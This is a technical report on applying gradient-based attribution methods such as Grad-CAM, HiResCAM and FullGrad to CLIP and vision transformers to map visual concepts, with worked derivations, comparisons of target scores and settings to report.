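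FullGrad gives finer detail than Grad-CAM or HiResCAM, with highlights that follow the edges of objects and fill their interior. This makes it attractive for small parts like a wing bar, and the standard version seems reasonable for finding regions that a model ignores altogether. However, the standard version takes absolute values, which is a serious problem when comparing concepts on one photograph. The obvious fix is to keep the signs. The signed version did best on the digit change, but Khakzar and colleagues did not include it in their comparison, so its advantage on photographs is a guess.

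## Choosing the number that stands for the concept

Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and FullGrad all backpropagate from a single number. When the target is a concept such as "striped wing", the user has to choose that number. In a vision-language model, it might be the model's score for "this text matches this image", the similarity of two embeddings, or the score of a selected answer. Papers often fail to report the choice. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, read 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a related method to transformers. Most did not fully explain how they had adapted the method, and the target score was among the missing details.

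There are five main candidates for the number that stands for a concept. In the table, $z$ is the image embedding, $t$ the text embedding, $a$ a layer's activations, $v$ a concept vector and $c_k$ the score of concept $k$ in a bottleneck.

| Target score | Formula | Question for the map |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP score with a text | $\cos(z,t)$ | Which locations does the similarity to this phrase depend on? |
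| Softmax over competing prompts | $e^{y_c}/\sum_i e^{y_i}$, with $y_i$ the scaled CLIP scores | Which locations favour this phrase over the others on the list? |
| Projection on a concept vector | $a \cdot v$ | Which locations push this layer's activations in the concept's direction? |
| Activation of a learned sparse feature | $\mathrm{ReLU}(u \cdot a + b)$ | Which locations switch this feature on? |
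| Class score through a bottleneck | $\sum_k w_k c_k$ | Which locations support the class by way of the listed concepts? |

The exact wording of the phrase matters for the first two. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022) used CLIP to outline objects without pixel-level labels in *CLIP is Also an Efficient Segmenter*, and found that maps for "person" tended to mark only the face. Changing the text to "person with clothes, people, human" raised the overlap with the outlined people from 43.6% to 51.6%. A user who maps "wing" instead of "striped wing of a bird" may likewise be asking CLIP about something slightly different.

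A sparse feature is one of many directions that an auxiliary network learns from unlabelled activations. Only a few of these features are active for any one image, and people name them afterwards. A map of a sparse feature or a concept vector shows what a layer's activations contain, but later layers may not use that information. Of the five targets, only the class score through a bottleneck includes a concept's effect on a prediction.

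### Can gradient methods explain concepts?

Kazmierczak and colleagues write that Grad-CAM, FullGrad and HiResCAM require differentiable computations, "a constraint that does not apply to conceptual representations". This is true if it means that researchers can locate concepts without gradients, as the paper's own method, CHILI, does by adding up contributions from attention heads. But it could also mean that concept representations don't provide the differentiable computations that gradient methods need, which is wrong as a general claim.

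The Grad-CAM abstract refers to "any target concept", and Selvaraju and colleagues allow the target to be any differentiable activation in the network. They focused on decisions such as classes, captions and answers, and did not test the method on concept vectors or sparse features. Lin and colleagues provide direct evidence for CLIP scores, from which they computed Grad-CAM maps for 20 object names. The same procedure works for "striped wing", since CLIP processes class names and concepts in the same way.

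Kazmierczak and colleagues also include Grad-CAM in their comparison, where its maps overlap ImageNet objects by 44.50%, compared with 60.22% for CHILI. They may not have rerun it, since their figures for Grad-CAM and five other older methods exactly match those that *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) had reported earlier. Gandelsman and colleagues made their maps from descriptions such as "An image of a {class}", so the target was already the similarity to a text, and one would only have to replace the class description with a concept description to get a concept map.

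Kazmierczak and colleagues leave Grad-CAM out of the part of their comparison that covers object parts, where they test CHILI against only one other method. We therefore can't tell from their results how well Grad-CAM locates concepts.

Giulivi and Boracchi (2024) similarly claim in *Concept Visualization* that existing saliency methods can explain only the classes a model was trained to predict. Their example is a cat-or-dog classifier that uses CLIP's image embedding. When it labels a tiger "cat", a map for "feline" might help explain why, but the classifier has no "feline" output. However, the CLIP encoder inside it can still produce a differentiable "feline" score if the user also has CLIP's text encoder.

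### When the gradient is zero or undefined

The claim applies more strongly when the concept score comes from a step that is not smooth. Suppose a bottleneck counts "striped wing" as present whenever the CLIP score exceeds 0.25. Scores of 0.26 and 0.31 both become 1, and a small change to the image changes neither output. The gradient is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. The same happens when a model passes on only the names of its ten highest-scoring concepts, because a small change to the image usually leaves the list unchanged.

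Sparse features cause this problem because they are designed so that most are inactive on any given image. An inactive ReLU passes back a gradient of zero, so a gradient map of "striped wing" is blank whenever the feature is off. In this case and the threshold case, the user can instead explain the number just before the non-smooth step, which is $u \cdot a + b$ for the ReLU and the CLIP score for the threshold. The resulting map shows what moves the concept toward or away from being counted as present.

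If another model outputs the concept as text, there may be no such number to use, because gradients can't pass through a sentence that a captioning model has already written. A user with access to the captioning model can explain the log-probability of the words "striped wing", as Selvaraju and colleagues did for whole captions. Without that access, the user can fall back on perturbation. Using a language model to propose the list of concepts, which Kazmierczak and colleagues describe as common practice, doesn't cause this problem, because the CLIP score for each phrase on the list is still differentiable.

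Giulivi and Boracchi score a concept by ranking it against about 7,000 entries from WordNet, a dictionary organized as a hierarchy. The score is the fraction of entries whose definitions are less similar to the image than the concept is. They use a rank because a patch of plain blue contains so little detail that it may have a low similarity to every phrase, including "sky". For a broad concept such as "fruit", they take the highest rank among its kinds, such as "banana". The drawback is that a rank changes only when two entries swap places, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

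Each map is made by computing the score for overlapping crops of 64 and 128 pixels and giving each pixel the average score of the crops around it. On a workstation GPU, this took about 4 seconds for "dog" and up to 14 seconds for the broadest concept. Because CLIP processes each crop in isolation, the map can't show when CLIP recognizes a wing in the full photograph partly from the rest of the bird.

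### Why a map of the CLIP score can sum to zero

Multiplying the gradient of the CLIP score by activations, as HiResCAM does, gives a result that is easy to misread, even where the gradient exists. The derivation here is original to this report.

Suppose the image embedding is a sum of patch contributions, $z = \sum_p c_p$, and the text embedding $t$ has length 1. The CLIP score is

$$s(z) = \frac{z \cdot t}{\lVert z \rVert}$$

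Doubling $z$ doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the score stays the same. Now increase $z$ by a tiny fraction $\epsilon$. The score does not change, but by the definition of the gradient it changes by $\epsilon \, \nabla s \cdot z$. Therefore

$$\nabla s \cdot z = 0$$

The derivation of FullGrad uses the same argument for a score that doubles when the input doubles, so gradient times input sums to that score. Cosine similarity does not depend on the length of its input vector, so gradient times input always sums to zero.

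Take two patches that contribute $(3,0)$ and $(0,4)$, and a text embedding $(1,0)$. The image embedding is $(3,4)$, with length 5, and the score is $3/5 = 0.6$. The gradient is

$$\nabla s = \frac{t}{\lVert z \rVert} - s\,\frac{z}{\lVert z \rVert^2} = (0.2,\,0) - 0.6 \cdot \frac{(3,\,4)}{25} = (0.128,\,-0.096)$$

The first patch receives $3 \times 0.128 = +0.384$ and the second $4 \times (-0.096) = -0.384$. If we instead treat the length as a constant 5, the gradient is $t/5 = (0.2, 0)$, and the patches receive 0.6 and 0, which sum to the score.

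In general, the attribution to patch $p$ with the full gradient is

$$\nabla s \cdot c_p = \frac{c_p \cdot t}{\lVert z \rVert} - s\,\frac{c_p \cdot z}{\lVert z \rVert^2}$$

The first term is the attribution with the length held fixed. The fraction in the second term is the patch's share of the embedding (0.36 and 0.64 in the example), and these shares add up to 1. So the full gradient gives each patch its contribution minus the score times its share. A patch that contributes positively, but less than the score times its share, gets a negative value, which Grad-CAM and most displays of HiResCAM set to zero.

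HiResCAM's guarantee therefore does not hold for the CLIP score, which is not a linear function of the features. If the layers between the feature map and the embedding are linear and have no biases, the cells for a CLIP score sum to zero whatever the score is. The cells are still valid as sensitivities, since increasing the first patch's contribution by 1% raises the score by about 0.0038. With biases or further non-linear layers, as in the real CLIP, the sum can differ from zero, but there is no reason to expect it to equal the score.

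This can fail badly on a close-up photograph of a striped wing. If every patch contributes the same vector, each contributes exactly its share, and the map is zero everywhere, however high the score. In practice the patches would differ slightly, and rescaling the map for display would magnify those differences into a pattern.

Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, offers another way to see the problem. The Shapley value of a patch is its average effect on the score over all the orders in which the patches could be added. Cai proves that HiResCAM's cells equal the Shapley values when a straight-line approximation replaces the score. For cosine similarity the approximation is poor even with two patches:

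| Attribution | First patch | Second patch | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient times contribution | 0.384 | −0.384 | 0 |
| Length held fixed | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Fall in score when the patch is removed | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Exact Shapley value | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.6 |

The Shapley values count the score of an empty embedding as zero, although strictly it is undefined.

Holding the length fixed restores completeness, but it gives the second patch 0 even though removing that patch would raise the score from 0.6 to 1. The full gradient correctly shows that the second patch lowers the score. The fixed-length version is therefore better for finding the evidence for "striped wing", and the full gradient is better for finding what dilutes it. In code, the two may differ by a single line that determines whether gradients pass through the embedding's normalization. Gandelsman and colleagues avoid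 the problem by taking the inner product of each patch's contribution with the text embedding, which gives the same map as a fixed length after rescaling.

### Raw scores and softmax scores

A raw CLIP score involves one phrase, while a softmax score also depends on the other phrases being compared. Before the softmax, CLIP divides each cosine by a small number $\tau$, the temperature, which enlarges the differences between phrases. *Foundation Model Assisted Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2023) writes the result as $y = \cos(z,t)/\tau$.

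Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive the gradient of a probability $p_c$ with respect to any input or activation $x$. With the terms rearranged, it is

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x} = p_c \sum_{i \neq c} p_i \left( \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial x} - \frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x} \right)$$

A softmax map therefore shows differences between the target phrase and its competitors, with more probable competitors given more weight. Suppose the wing contributes 3 to the raw score for "striped wing" and the head contributes 5. For "plain wing", the wing contributes −1 and the head again contributes 5. The raw map for "striped wing" is brightest on the head. Subtracting the contributions for "plain wing" leaves 4 for the wing and 0 for the head, so the softmax map marks only the wing.

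If the only competing prompt is "red car", to which the wing contributes 0 and the head −1, the differences are 3 for the wing and 6 for the head, so the head is brightest again. Both softmax maps are correct, but the first shows what separates striped wings from plain ones, and the second shows what separates a striped-winged bird from a car. A softmax map is therefore hard to interpret without its list of competing prompts.

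Lin and colleagues built Softmax-GradCAM on this effect. With raw CLIP scores, their maps for "boat" also covered the water and their maps for "train" covered the railway. They suspected that this is because one caption can mention several things, so CLIP's training doesn't force categories to compete. They replaced the raw score in Grad-CAM with the softmax and added prompts for common backgrounds. On PASCAL VOC 2012, the average overlap with the outlined objects rose as follows:

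| Target score | Overlap with outlines |
|---|---|
| Raw CLIP score | 49.4% |
| Softmax over the 20 object classes | 53.3% |
| Softmax with background prompts added | 58.6% |

The overlap for "boat" improved by 22.8 points, which is a large gain in localization but little evidence of faithfulness. If water raises CLIP's raw score for "boat", the raw map correctly includes the water. Adding a "water" prompt removes the water from the map without changing the model, so someone looking for spurious cues would lose the evidence they need.

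Lerma and Lucas argue for using softmax scores in general. Adding the same quantity to every raw score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but if that quantity depends on the image, it changes the gradients of the raw scores. Two classifiers can therefore give identical predictions but very different maps when the maps are computed from raw scores. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this with a network altered so that all its raw scores depend strongly on one corner of the final pooling layer. The alteration strongly distorted the Grad-CAM maps computed from raw scores but left the softmax maps and the predictions unchanged.

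This argument is strong when the model outputs a softmax over a fixed list. It does not apply to a concept bottleneck that passes raw CLIP scores to a linear layer, because adding 0.1 to every concept score can change the predicted class. The bottleneck uses the raw score, so a map of that score is the faithful choice. CLIP's training also limits such uniform shifts, because it compares each text with many images as well as each image with many texts.

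A common objection to softmax targets is that their gradients vanish when a probability is close to 1. Lerma and Lucas therefore suggest that Grad-CAM may do better with raw scores, and methods that average gradients along a path, such as integrated gradients, with softmax scores. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports the opposite, with CAM-type methods performing better with probabilities and integration-based methods with raw scores.

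Grad-CAM's formula suggests that vanishing gradients may do little harm. When $p_c$ approaches 1, the whole map becomes fainter, but rescaling for display restores its brightness unless the numbers are too small for the computer to represent accurately. The vanishing gradients mainly make it harder to compare brightness across images. The logarithm of the probability is a third option, and its gradient is the softmax gradient divided by $p_c$. Because $p_c$ is a single number for the whole image, the Grad-CAM maps for the probability and its logarithm should match after rescaling. Lerma and Lucas saw barely any difference in their example. The logarithm is useful mainly for a concept with a probability near zero, because it removes the tiny factor $p_c$ from the gradient.

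None of these options solves the zero-sum problem. Scaling the image embedding doesn't change any of the cosines, so it doesn't change the softmax or its logarithm either.

### The class score through a bottleneck

In a bottleneck with a linear final layer, the class score is a weighted sum of concept scores, and the chain rule gives its gradient as the same weighted sum of concept gradients. Take two concepts, "striped wing" with weight 2 and "red beak" with weight −1:

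$$y = 2c_1 - c_2, \qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial A} = 2\,\frac{\partial c_1}{\partial A} - \frac{\partial c_2}{\partial A}$$

For Grad-CAM without its final ReLU and for HiResCAM, the class map is therefore twice the "striped wing" map minus the "red beak" map. Suppose the concept maps are complete, with no biases and with the embedding length held fixed if the scores come from CLIP:

| Location | "Striped wing" | "Red beak" | Class |
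|---|---|---|---|
| Wing | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Head | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Branch | 0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Sum (the score) | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The head supports "striped wing" but counts against the class, because it supports "red beak" more strongly. The branch supports the class only because it lowers the "red beak" score. If ReLU removes the negative values from each concept map, the branch disappears from both concept maps but remains in the class map. Rescaling each concept map separately would also hide the differences between the concepts' weights and scores. A user who wants to combine concept maps therefore needs the signed, unscaled values.

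The class map alone doesn't show which concept made a location bright. Kazmierczak and colleagues use DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, to measure how much each concept contributed to the predicted class, then draw a separate map for each of the top five. In the example, "striped wing" contributes $2 \times 0.4 = 0.8$ and "red beak" contributes $-0.3$. The two concept maps show where each score came from.

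If the final layer is not linear, the derivative $\partial y/\partial c_k$ at the current image replaces the fixed weight $w_k$. The class map is still a weighted sum, but its weights apply only to that image, so the same concept may count for the class in one image and against it in another. A hard threshold between the concepts and the class makes the derivative zero and the class map blank, even if every concept has a good map.

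## Applying Grad-CAM to a vision transformer

After choosing a target score, the user has to decide where in the network to collect activations and gradients. For convolutional networks, Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer. Most current CLIP-type models encode images with a vision transformer, which has no such layer, so "Grad-CAM on CLIP" could mean any of several procedures. Two of them can give very different maps for the same model, photograph and phrase.

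The examples below use ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer with 12 layers. It converts a 224×224-pixel image into 196 patch tokens and adds a class token, giving 197 tokens, each a vector of 768 numbers.

### The layer and the tensor

The user first picks one of the 12 layers. Patch tokens in early layers correspond most closely to their own image patches, but those in later layers have richer features. Wall and colleagues drew maps from every layer of a ViT-B/16 and found that the middle layers often localized a terrier more plausibly than the last layer, though this comparison used only one photograph.

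Each layer also contains several tensors (arrays of numbers) that could be used in place of the feature maps. The layer normalizes its input tokens, applies attention, and adds the result to the unnormalized input. It then normalizes this sum, passes each token through the feed-forward network, and adds the output to the sum. The running total is called the residual stream. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a token's 768 numbers from each number, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Attention runs in 12 parallel heads, each with its own attention weights.

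| Tensor | Size in ViT-B/16 | What Grad-CAM treats as a channel |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized tokens entering attention | 197 × 768 | One of the 768 dimensions |
| Attention matrix | 197 × 197 per head | One head |
| Head output | 197 × 64 per head | One of a head's 64 dimensions |
| Normalized tokens entering the feed-forward network | 197 × 768 | One of the 768 dimensions |
| Feed-forward output | 197 × 768 | One of the 768 dimensions |
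| Residual stream after the layer | 197 × 768 | One of the 768 dimensions |

Each row of the attention matrix contains one token's attention weights over all 197 tokens. To draw a map, the user normally takes the class token's row and keeps the 196 patch weights. This map shows which patches the class token attends to, whereas the other tensors show which patches contain features that count toward the score. Models that mix image and text tokens also have cross-attention matrices between words and patches.

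The normalized tokens entering attention are a common choice of activations for Grad-CAM. Lin and colleagues used those from the last layer for their CLIP maps. From the second layer on, these tokens have already been through attention in earlier layers, so Wall and colleagues' description of them as free of any exchange between patches is true only within the layer.

A gradient taken at this tensor also captures only the influence a token has on later layers through attention. It misses the token's influence through the residual connection, which carries the token past attention unchanged. In the last layer, this omission doesn't matter for the patch tokens, because they can affect the class token only through attention.

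### From 197 tokens to a heatmap

Let $F_{ik}$ be the value of channel $k$ in token $i$, where token 0 is the class token and tokens 1 to 196 are the patches. Let $s$ be the target score. There are two usual ways to get a weight for each channel:

$$\alpha_k^{\text{patch}} = \frac{1}{196}\sum_{i=1}^{196}\frac{\partial s}{\partial F_{ik}}, \qquad \alpha_k^{\text{class}} = \frac{\partial s}{\partial F_{0k}}$$

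The patch average corresponds directly to Grad-CAM's average over positions. The other version takes the gradient at the class token and applies it to the patches. This assumes that a channel means the same thing in a patch token as in the class token, which the architecture does not guarantee.

Suppose the user chooses the normalized tokens entering attention in the last layer and averages the gradient over patches. The rest of the path is

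$$M_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{768}\alpha_k^{\text{patch}} F_{ik}\Big), \qquad i = 1,\dots,196$$

$$H_{rc} = M_{14(r-1)+c}, \qquad \hat H = \frac{H - \min H}{\max H - \min H}$$

The class token has no place in the image, so the user drops it. The user then arranges the other 196 numbers row by row in a 14 × 14 grid, which is as coarse as the Grad-CAM map of VGG-16. The user enlarges the grid to 224 × 224 pixels, usually with bilinear interpolation, which smooths the map and makes it harder to see that each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels. The last formula rescales the map to run from 0 to 1, which removes any information about how large its values were.

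With the attention matrix or the head outputs, the user must also combine 12 heads. Suppose one head gives a patch the value 3 and another gives it −5. Adding them first gives −2, which ReLU turns into 0. Applying ReLU to each head first gives 3 + 0 = 3, so the patch is bright. Some published methods skip the averaging step and multiply each attention weight by its own gradient. These methods are closer to HiResCAM than to Grad-CAM, although they are usually published as Grad-CAM.

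Using each of the six tensors with two kinds of weight, and adding the raw attention of the class token, gives 13 maps per layer, or 156 for 12 layers. Different target scores and ways to combine heads would add more. Wall and colleagues put the number of plausible maps for one model and image at "well over 100". In their terrier example, some maps highlighted the dog, others its surroundings, and some looked almost inverted. Dong and Crisan (2025), in *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models*, also got a different map for every layer and input token when they adapted an attention-based version of Grad-CAM to models that answer questions about charts.

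A user who tries several of these options and keeps the one with the best-looking result is selecting for plausibility rather than faithfulness. Grad-ECLIP and LeGrad, two methods designed for CLIP-type transformers, fix many of the choices in advance.

### Why the last layer can come out blank

A standard vision transformer computes its output from the class token alone. After attention in the last layer, the feed-forward network processes each token separately, so changing a patch token at that stage cannot change the score, and its gradient is exactly zero.

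If the user takes the feed-forward output or the residual stream of the last layer, every term in $\alpha_k^{\text{patch}}$ is zero, so all 768 weights and the map are zero. The same happens with the normalized tokens entering the feed-forward network. The normalized tokens entering attention avoid this problem because the class token still attends to them.

The class-token weights $\alpha_k^{\text{class}}$ do not vanish, so using them produces a heatmap. But in the last layer's feed-forward output or residual stream, patch tokens can no longer affect the score. The heatmap there shows how far each patch token points in the direction that would raise the score if the class token moved that way. It may localize objects well, but it does not attribute the score to those tokens.

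Another workaround is to replace the class token with the average of the patch tokens when computing the image embedding. Lin and colleagues compared the two versions and, according to Wall and colleagues, found that averaging gave more complete maps of the objects, while the class token gave sharper ones. The change is reasonable for outlining objects but is a drawback for explaining CLIP, because CLIP's score comes from the class token and the averaged version explains a different score.

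Some models, such as SigLIP, a close relative of CLIP, have no class token, so methods that depend on one need a replacement for it.

### What published papers report

The August 2026 audit by Wall and colleagues measured how often researchers explain these choices. They searched Google Scholar on 17 April 2026 for papers since 2021 that mention both Grad-CAM and vision transformers. They kept about 550 candidates from three open sources: the archive of the main computer vision conferences, the NeurIPS proceedings and the journal *IEEE Access*. They screened these by hand and found 175 that applied Grad-CAM or a related method to a transformer.

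| What the paper cites or explains | Papers |
|---|---|
| Only methods made for convolutional networks | 101 |
| A justification of its own, or a transformer version that it says it follows | 26 |
| A transformer version, without saying that it follows it | 18 |
| Only a software library | 17 |
| No earlier work on Grad-CAM | 13 |

Of the 26 papers in the second row, 13 introduced or specified a distinct method and the other 13 reused one. Wall and colleagues could not determine the exact tensor that five of the 13 distinct methods used. Of all 175 papers, 135 used the maps only as illustrations, where an unclear description of the method does limited harm. But 23 used them inside a larger method, for example to outline objects, and 17 used them for quantitative analysis.

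The keyword search misses papers that describe the method in other words, the three sources leave out many specialist journals, and the count for 2026 is incomplete. Wall and colleagues also defined both terms broadly, counting FullGrad and Score-CAM as relatives of Grad-CAM and including hybrids of transformers and convolutional networks. They judged papers by their text, so a paper with vague prose and clear code would count as vague. The exact percentages may therefore not hold for the whole field, but the gap between 101 and 26 is wide enough that poor reporting is probably common.

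The audit did not test whether any of the maps were faithful, which can't be judged from how fully they were described.

### Patch tokens that no longer represent their patch

All of these recipes assume that each patch token still represents its own patch. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al., 2023) reports that in large, well-trained transformers some patch tokens do not. These tokens have unusually large norms (vector lengths) and tend to lie in areas with little information, such as plain background. A classifier trained to recognize the image's class from a single token did much better with high-norm tokens than with ordinary ones. The high-norm tokens had also lost information about their own patches. Darcet and colleagues suggest that the model uses redundant tokens to store and process information about the whole image.

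In a photograph of a bird against plain sky, a token over the sky may hold information about the bird, and the class token may draw on it. A "striped wing" map that highlights that patch of sky would correctly locate the token the model used, but would wrongly suggest that the evidence for the wing came from the sky pixels.

A high norm can also make a token appear too bright in the map. In the formula for $M_i$, a token whose vector is five times as long as its neighbour's and points in the same direction gets five times the value. Layer normalization removes most of this difference in length, so maps from normalized tokens should be less affected than maps from the residual stream. However, normalization cannot restore the lost information about position.

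*Vision Transformers Need Registers* addresses the high norms by training the model with registers, extra tokens that it can use for global information and that users ignore afterwards. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) avoids retraining. It traces the high norms to a small set of neurons and redirects their output to an added token when the model runs. In vision-language models, this improved the match between the text output and the relevant image regions.

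Registers may create a new problem for concept maps. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) points out that the class token can take global information from the registers instead of the patches, which may make that information harder to locate in the image. Registers also have no cells on the 14 × 14 grid, so the user drops them along with the class token. The map then leaves out evidence that passes through the registers, so a cleaner map may account for less of the score.

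Researchers are still working out what high-norm tokens contain. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) links them to structure and texture, and links registers to higher-level concepts. It studied self-supervised models, which learn from images alone, so the finding may not carry over to CLIP. Papers also define high-norm tokens differently. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) counts the top 2% of token norms in each model as outliers, or about four of 196 tokens per image on average. This rule labels some tokens as outliers in every model, even one whose norms are all similar. It is safer to plot the model's token norms before trusting an isolated bright spot in the background.

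### What happens to the guarantees of HiResCAM and FullGrad

HiResCAM's proof requires a feature map followed by a single linear layer. The closest match in CLIP's vision transformer is the residual stream after the last layer, where only a normalization and a linear map remain before the image embedding. But only the class token passes through these two steps, so the gradients for the patch tokens are zero and the HiResCAM map is blank.

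FullGrad's completeness fails for a different reason. Its derivation starts from a score that doubles when the input doubles. If two quantities both double, their product quadruples, so gradient times input gives twice the product instead of the product itself. Their quotient stays the same, so gradient times input gives zero. Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) prove versions of both results in *LibraGrad* with the biases included, so FullGrad's bias terms don't restore completeness.

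In a transformer, attention and layer normalization both break completeness. Attention multiplies vectors computed from the tokens by weights computed from the same tokens. Layer normalization divides each token by its own standard deviation, so gradient times input is almost exactly zero, much as it is for the cosine in the CLIP score. The smooth activation functions also break completeness, but Mehri and colleagues found that this has little effect in practice.

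One proposal changes only the backward pass, so the model's predictions stay the same. It treats the attention weights, the standard deviations and the gates of the activation functions as constants when computing the gradient. On 100 ImageNet images, this reduced the average gap between the score and the sum of FullGrad's attributions from 11.0 to 0.0 across seven models.

Mehri and colleagues also measured how well the maps worked. Their deletion test covers the patches ranked most important first and measures the damage to the model's accuracy. Their segmentation test compares the maps with outlined objects. Higher is better in both. The results below are for a large CLIP image encoder, with GradCAM+ and FullGrad+ as extended versions of the two methods:

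| Method | Deletion, standard gradient | Deletion, changed gradient | Segmentation, standard gradient | Segmentation, changed gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 28.0 | – | 37.8 | – |
| GradCAM+ | 33.0 | 36.2 | 43.0 | 47.4 |
| HiResCAM | 37.6 | 48.9 | 45.9 | 56.8 |
| FullGrad+ | 37.6 | 61.1 | 38.5 | 71.5 |

With standard gradients, GradCAM+ is only about five points better than random on either test. FullGrad+ gains the most from the change, which makes sense because it adds up gradients from every layer. Layer normalization seems to cause most of the problem with standard gradients. On another model, omitting the layer normalization part of the change lowered FullGrad+'s deletion score from 71.7 to 49.9, while omitting the attention part lowered it to 65.2.

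Mehri and colleagues claim that the change improves gradient methods "universally", but their results include exceptions. On DeiT3-H, another large transformer, GradCAM+'s segmentation score fell from 60.3 to 46.7. The CLIP encoder in the table had received further training on ImageNet classes, so the target was an ordinary class score. For text prompts, the only evidence is example pictures.

Treating attention weights as constants gives attributions that add up to the score but don't show why the class token attended to particular patches. If the bird's head causes the class token to attend to the wing, the changed gradient credits the wing for what the class token took from it but gives the bird's head no credit for directing attention there. This is often acceptable for a concept map, since the user mostly wants to know where the evidence came from. The method is less suitable for finding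 out whether the model needs the rest of the bird to recognize a striped wing.

### Reading CLIP's failures off the maps

Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025), in *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, used Grad-CAM to study binding, the ability to connect an attribute with the right object. They used CLIP ViT-L/14, which divides a 224-pixel image into 16 × 16 = 256 patches. One image contained a red square and a green circle. The Grad-CAM map for "a green circle" marked the circle, but the map for "a green square", which was not in the image, covered both shapes. On a photograph of a dog behind a flower pot, the map for "a dog" was focused, while the map for "a dog behind a pot" was scattered. The researchers conclude that CLIP detects colours, shapes and relations separately and fails to bind them.

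Their description leaves the exact method unclear. They took activations and gradients from the final feed-forward layer of the image encoder, but in their list of steps they specify only "a chosen layer". They define the target as the prompt's probability in one place and as its similarity score in another, and these can produce different maps.

The stated layer is harder to explain. If the gradient was taken at the last feed-forward output and averaged over the patches, every map should have been blank, but the published maps are not. The average may have included the class token, whose gradient would then supply all the weights, and the maps would show patch tokens that could no longer affect the score. Alternatively, the gradients may have come from an earlier point. Wall and colleagues consider a tensor after attention unlikely, arguing that such tensors are hard to reshape into a grid.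 This reason is weak, because by their own account these tensors have the same shape as the earlier ones.

Even with a clear procedure, the maps would be weak evidence of a binding failure. A red square and a green circle each match half of "a green square", so a model that binds correctly could draw some evidence from both and still give the prompt a low score. After rescaling, its map would look just as bright despite the low score. The scattered map for "a dog behind a pot" may come from tokens mixing. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues explain the diffuse activation maps of a neuron in layer 16 by this mixing and by the storage of global information in background tokens. Their explanation applies at least as well to Grad-CAM maps from the last of 24 layers.

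None of this shows that CLIP binds attributes well. Other studies have found binding failures by testing models' answers, which is more direct evidence. But four prompts on two images, run with an uncertain method, are too little evidence to identify the cause of those failures.

### Settings to report

Wall and colleagues ask authors to specify the tensor, the target score, how they handled tokens and heads, and how they mapped the result back to the image grid. Citing the original Grad-CAM paper or a software library does not supply these details. It also helps to say whether the layer was chosen before anyone looked at the maps. The table gives a full set of settings for one "striped wing" map, including a few that matter specifically for CLIP.

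| Setting | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and input | CLIP ViT-B/16, 224 × 224 pixels, no registers |
| Target score | Cosine similarity with "striped wing of a bird", no softmax |
| Competing prompts | None (list them all if the target is a softmax) |
| Layer, and how the user chose it | Layer 12 of 12, fixed in advance |
| Tensor | Normalized tokens entering attention |
| Gradient | Standard, including the normalization of the image embedding |
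| Channel weights | Average over the 196 patch tokens |
| Heads | None to combine for this tensor |
| Negative values | Set to zero after summing the channels |
| Tokens and grid | Class token dropped, 196 patches arranged row by row as 14 × 14 |
| Display | Bilinear enlargement, each map rescaled separately from 0 to 1 |

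## Attribution methods designed for CLIP

Grad-CAM treats a transformer's tokens like cells of a feature map. Most methods designed for CLIP-type models start from attention instead, because attention is the only step in which the class token receives information from the patches.

### The gradient of an attention weight

In one attention head, the class token receives a weighted average

$$o = \sum_i A_i v_i$$

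where $A_i$ is the attention weight on token $i$ and $v_i$ is its value vector, the information that the token passes on. Let $g$ be the gradient of the target score $s$ with respect to $o$. The chain rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial A_i} = g \cdot v_i$$

This attention gradient measures how fast the score would rise if the class token attended more to patch $i$. It can be large for a patch that gets almost no attention. Multiplying it by $A_i$ gives a first approximation of the patch's contribution to the score.

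Three of the four methods below use this gradient and differ mainly in what they multiply it by. Take a "striped wing" score, one layer, one head and four patches, with negative results set to zero:

| Patch | Attention | Gradient | Gradient × attention | Gradient alone | Gradient × softened attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wing | 0.10 | 5 | 0.50 | 5 | 2.96 |
| Head | 0.40 | 2 | 0.80 | 2 | 1.90 |
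| Branch | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sky | 0.49 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last three columns show simplified versions of Chefer's method, LeGrad and Grad-ECLIP. Only the Chefer column shows that the class token took more from the head than from the wing. The LeGrad and Grad-ECLIP columns are brightest on the wing, where a person would expect to find a striped wing, so they would probably score better on localization.

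### Accumulating relevance over layers

Chefer, Gur and Wolf published the first of these methods in 2021, in *Generic Attention-Model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*. Later papers call it CheferCAM, GAE or GAME. For each layer $l$ with $H$ heads, it computes a matrix over all pairs of tokens:

$$\bar A^{(l)} = I + \frac{1}{H}\sum_h \big(\nabla A_h^{(l)}\big)^+ \odot A_h^{(l)}$$

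Here $\nabla A$ is the attention gradient, $^+$ sets negative values to zero, and the identity matrix $I$ stands for the residual connection. The method multiplies the matrices of all layers, $R = \bar A^{(L)} \cdots \bar A^{(1)}$, and takes the class token's row of $R$ as the map.

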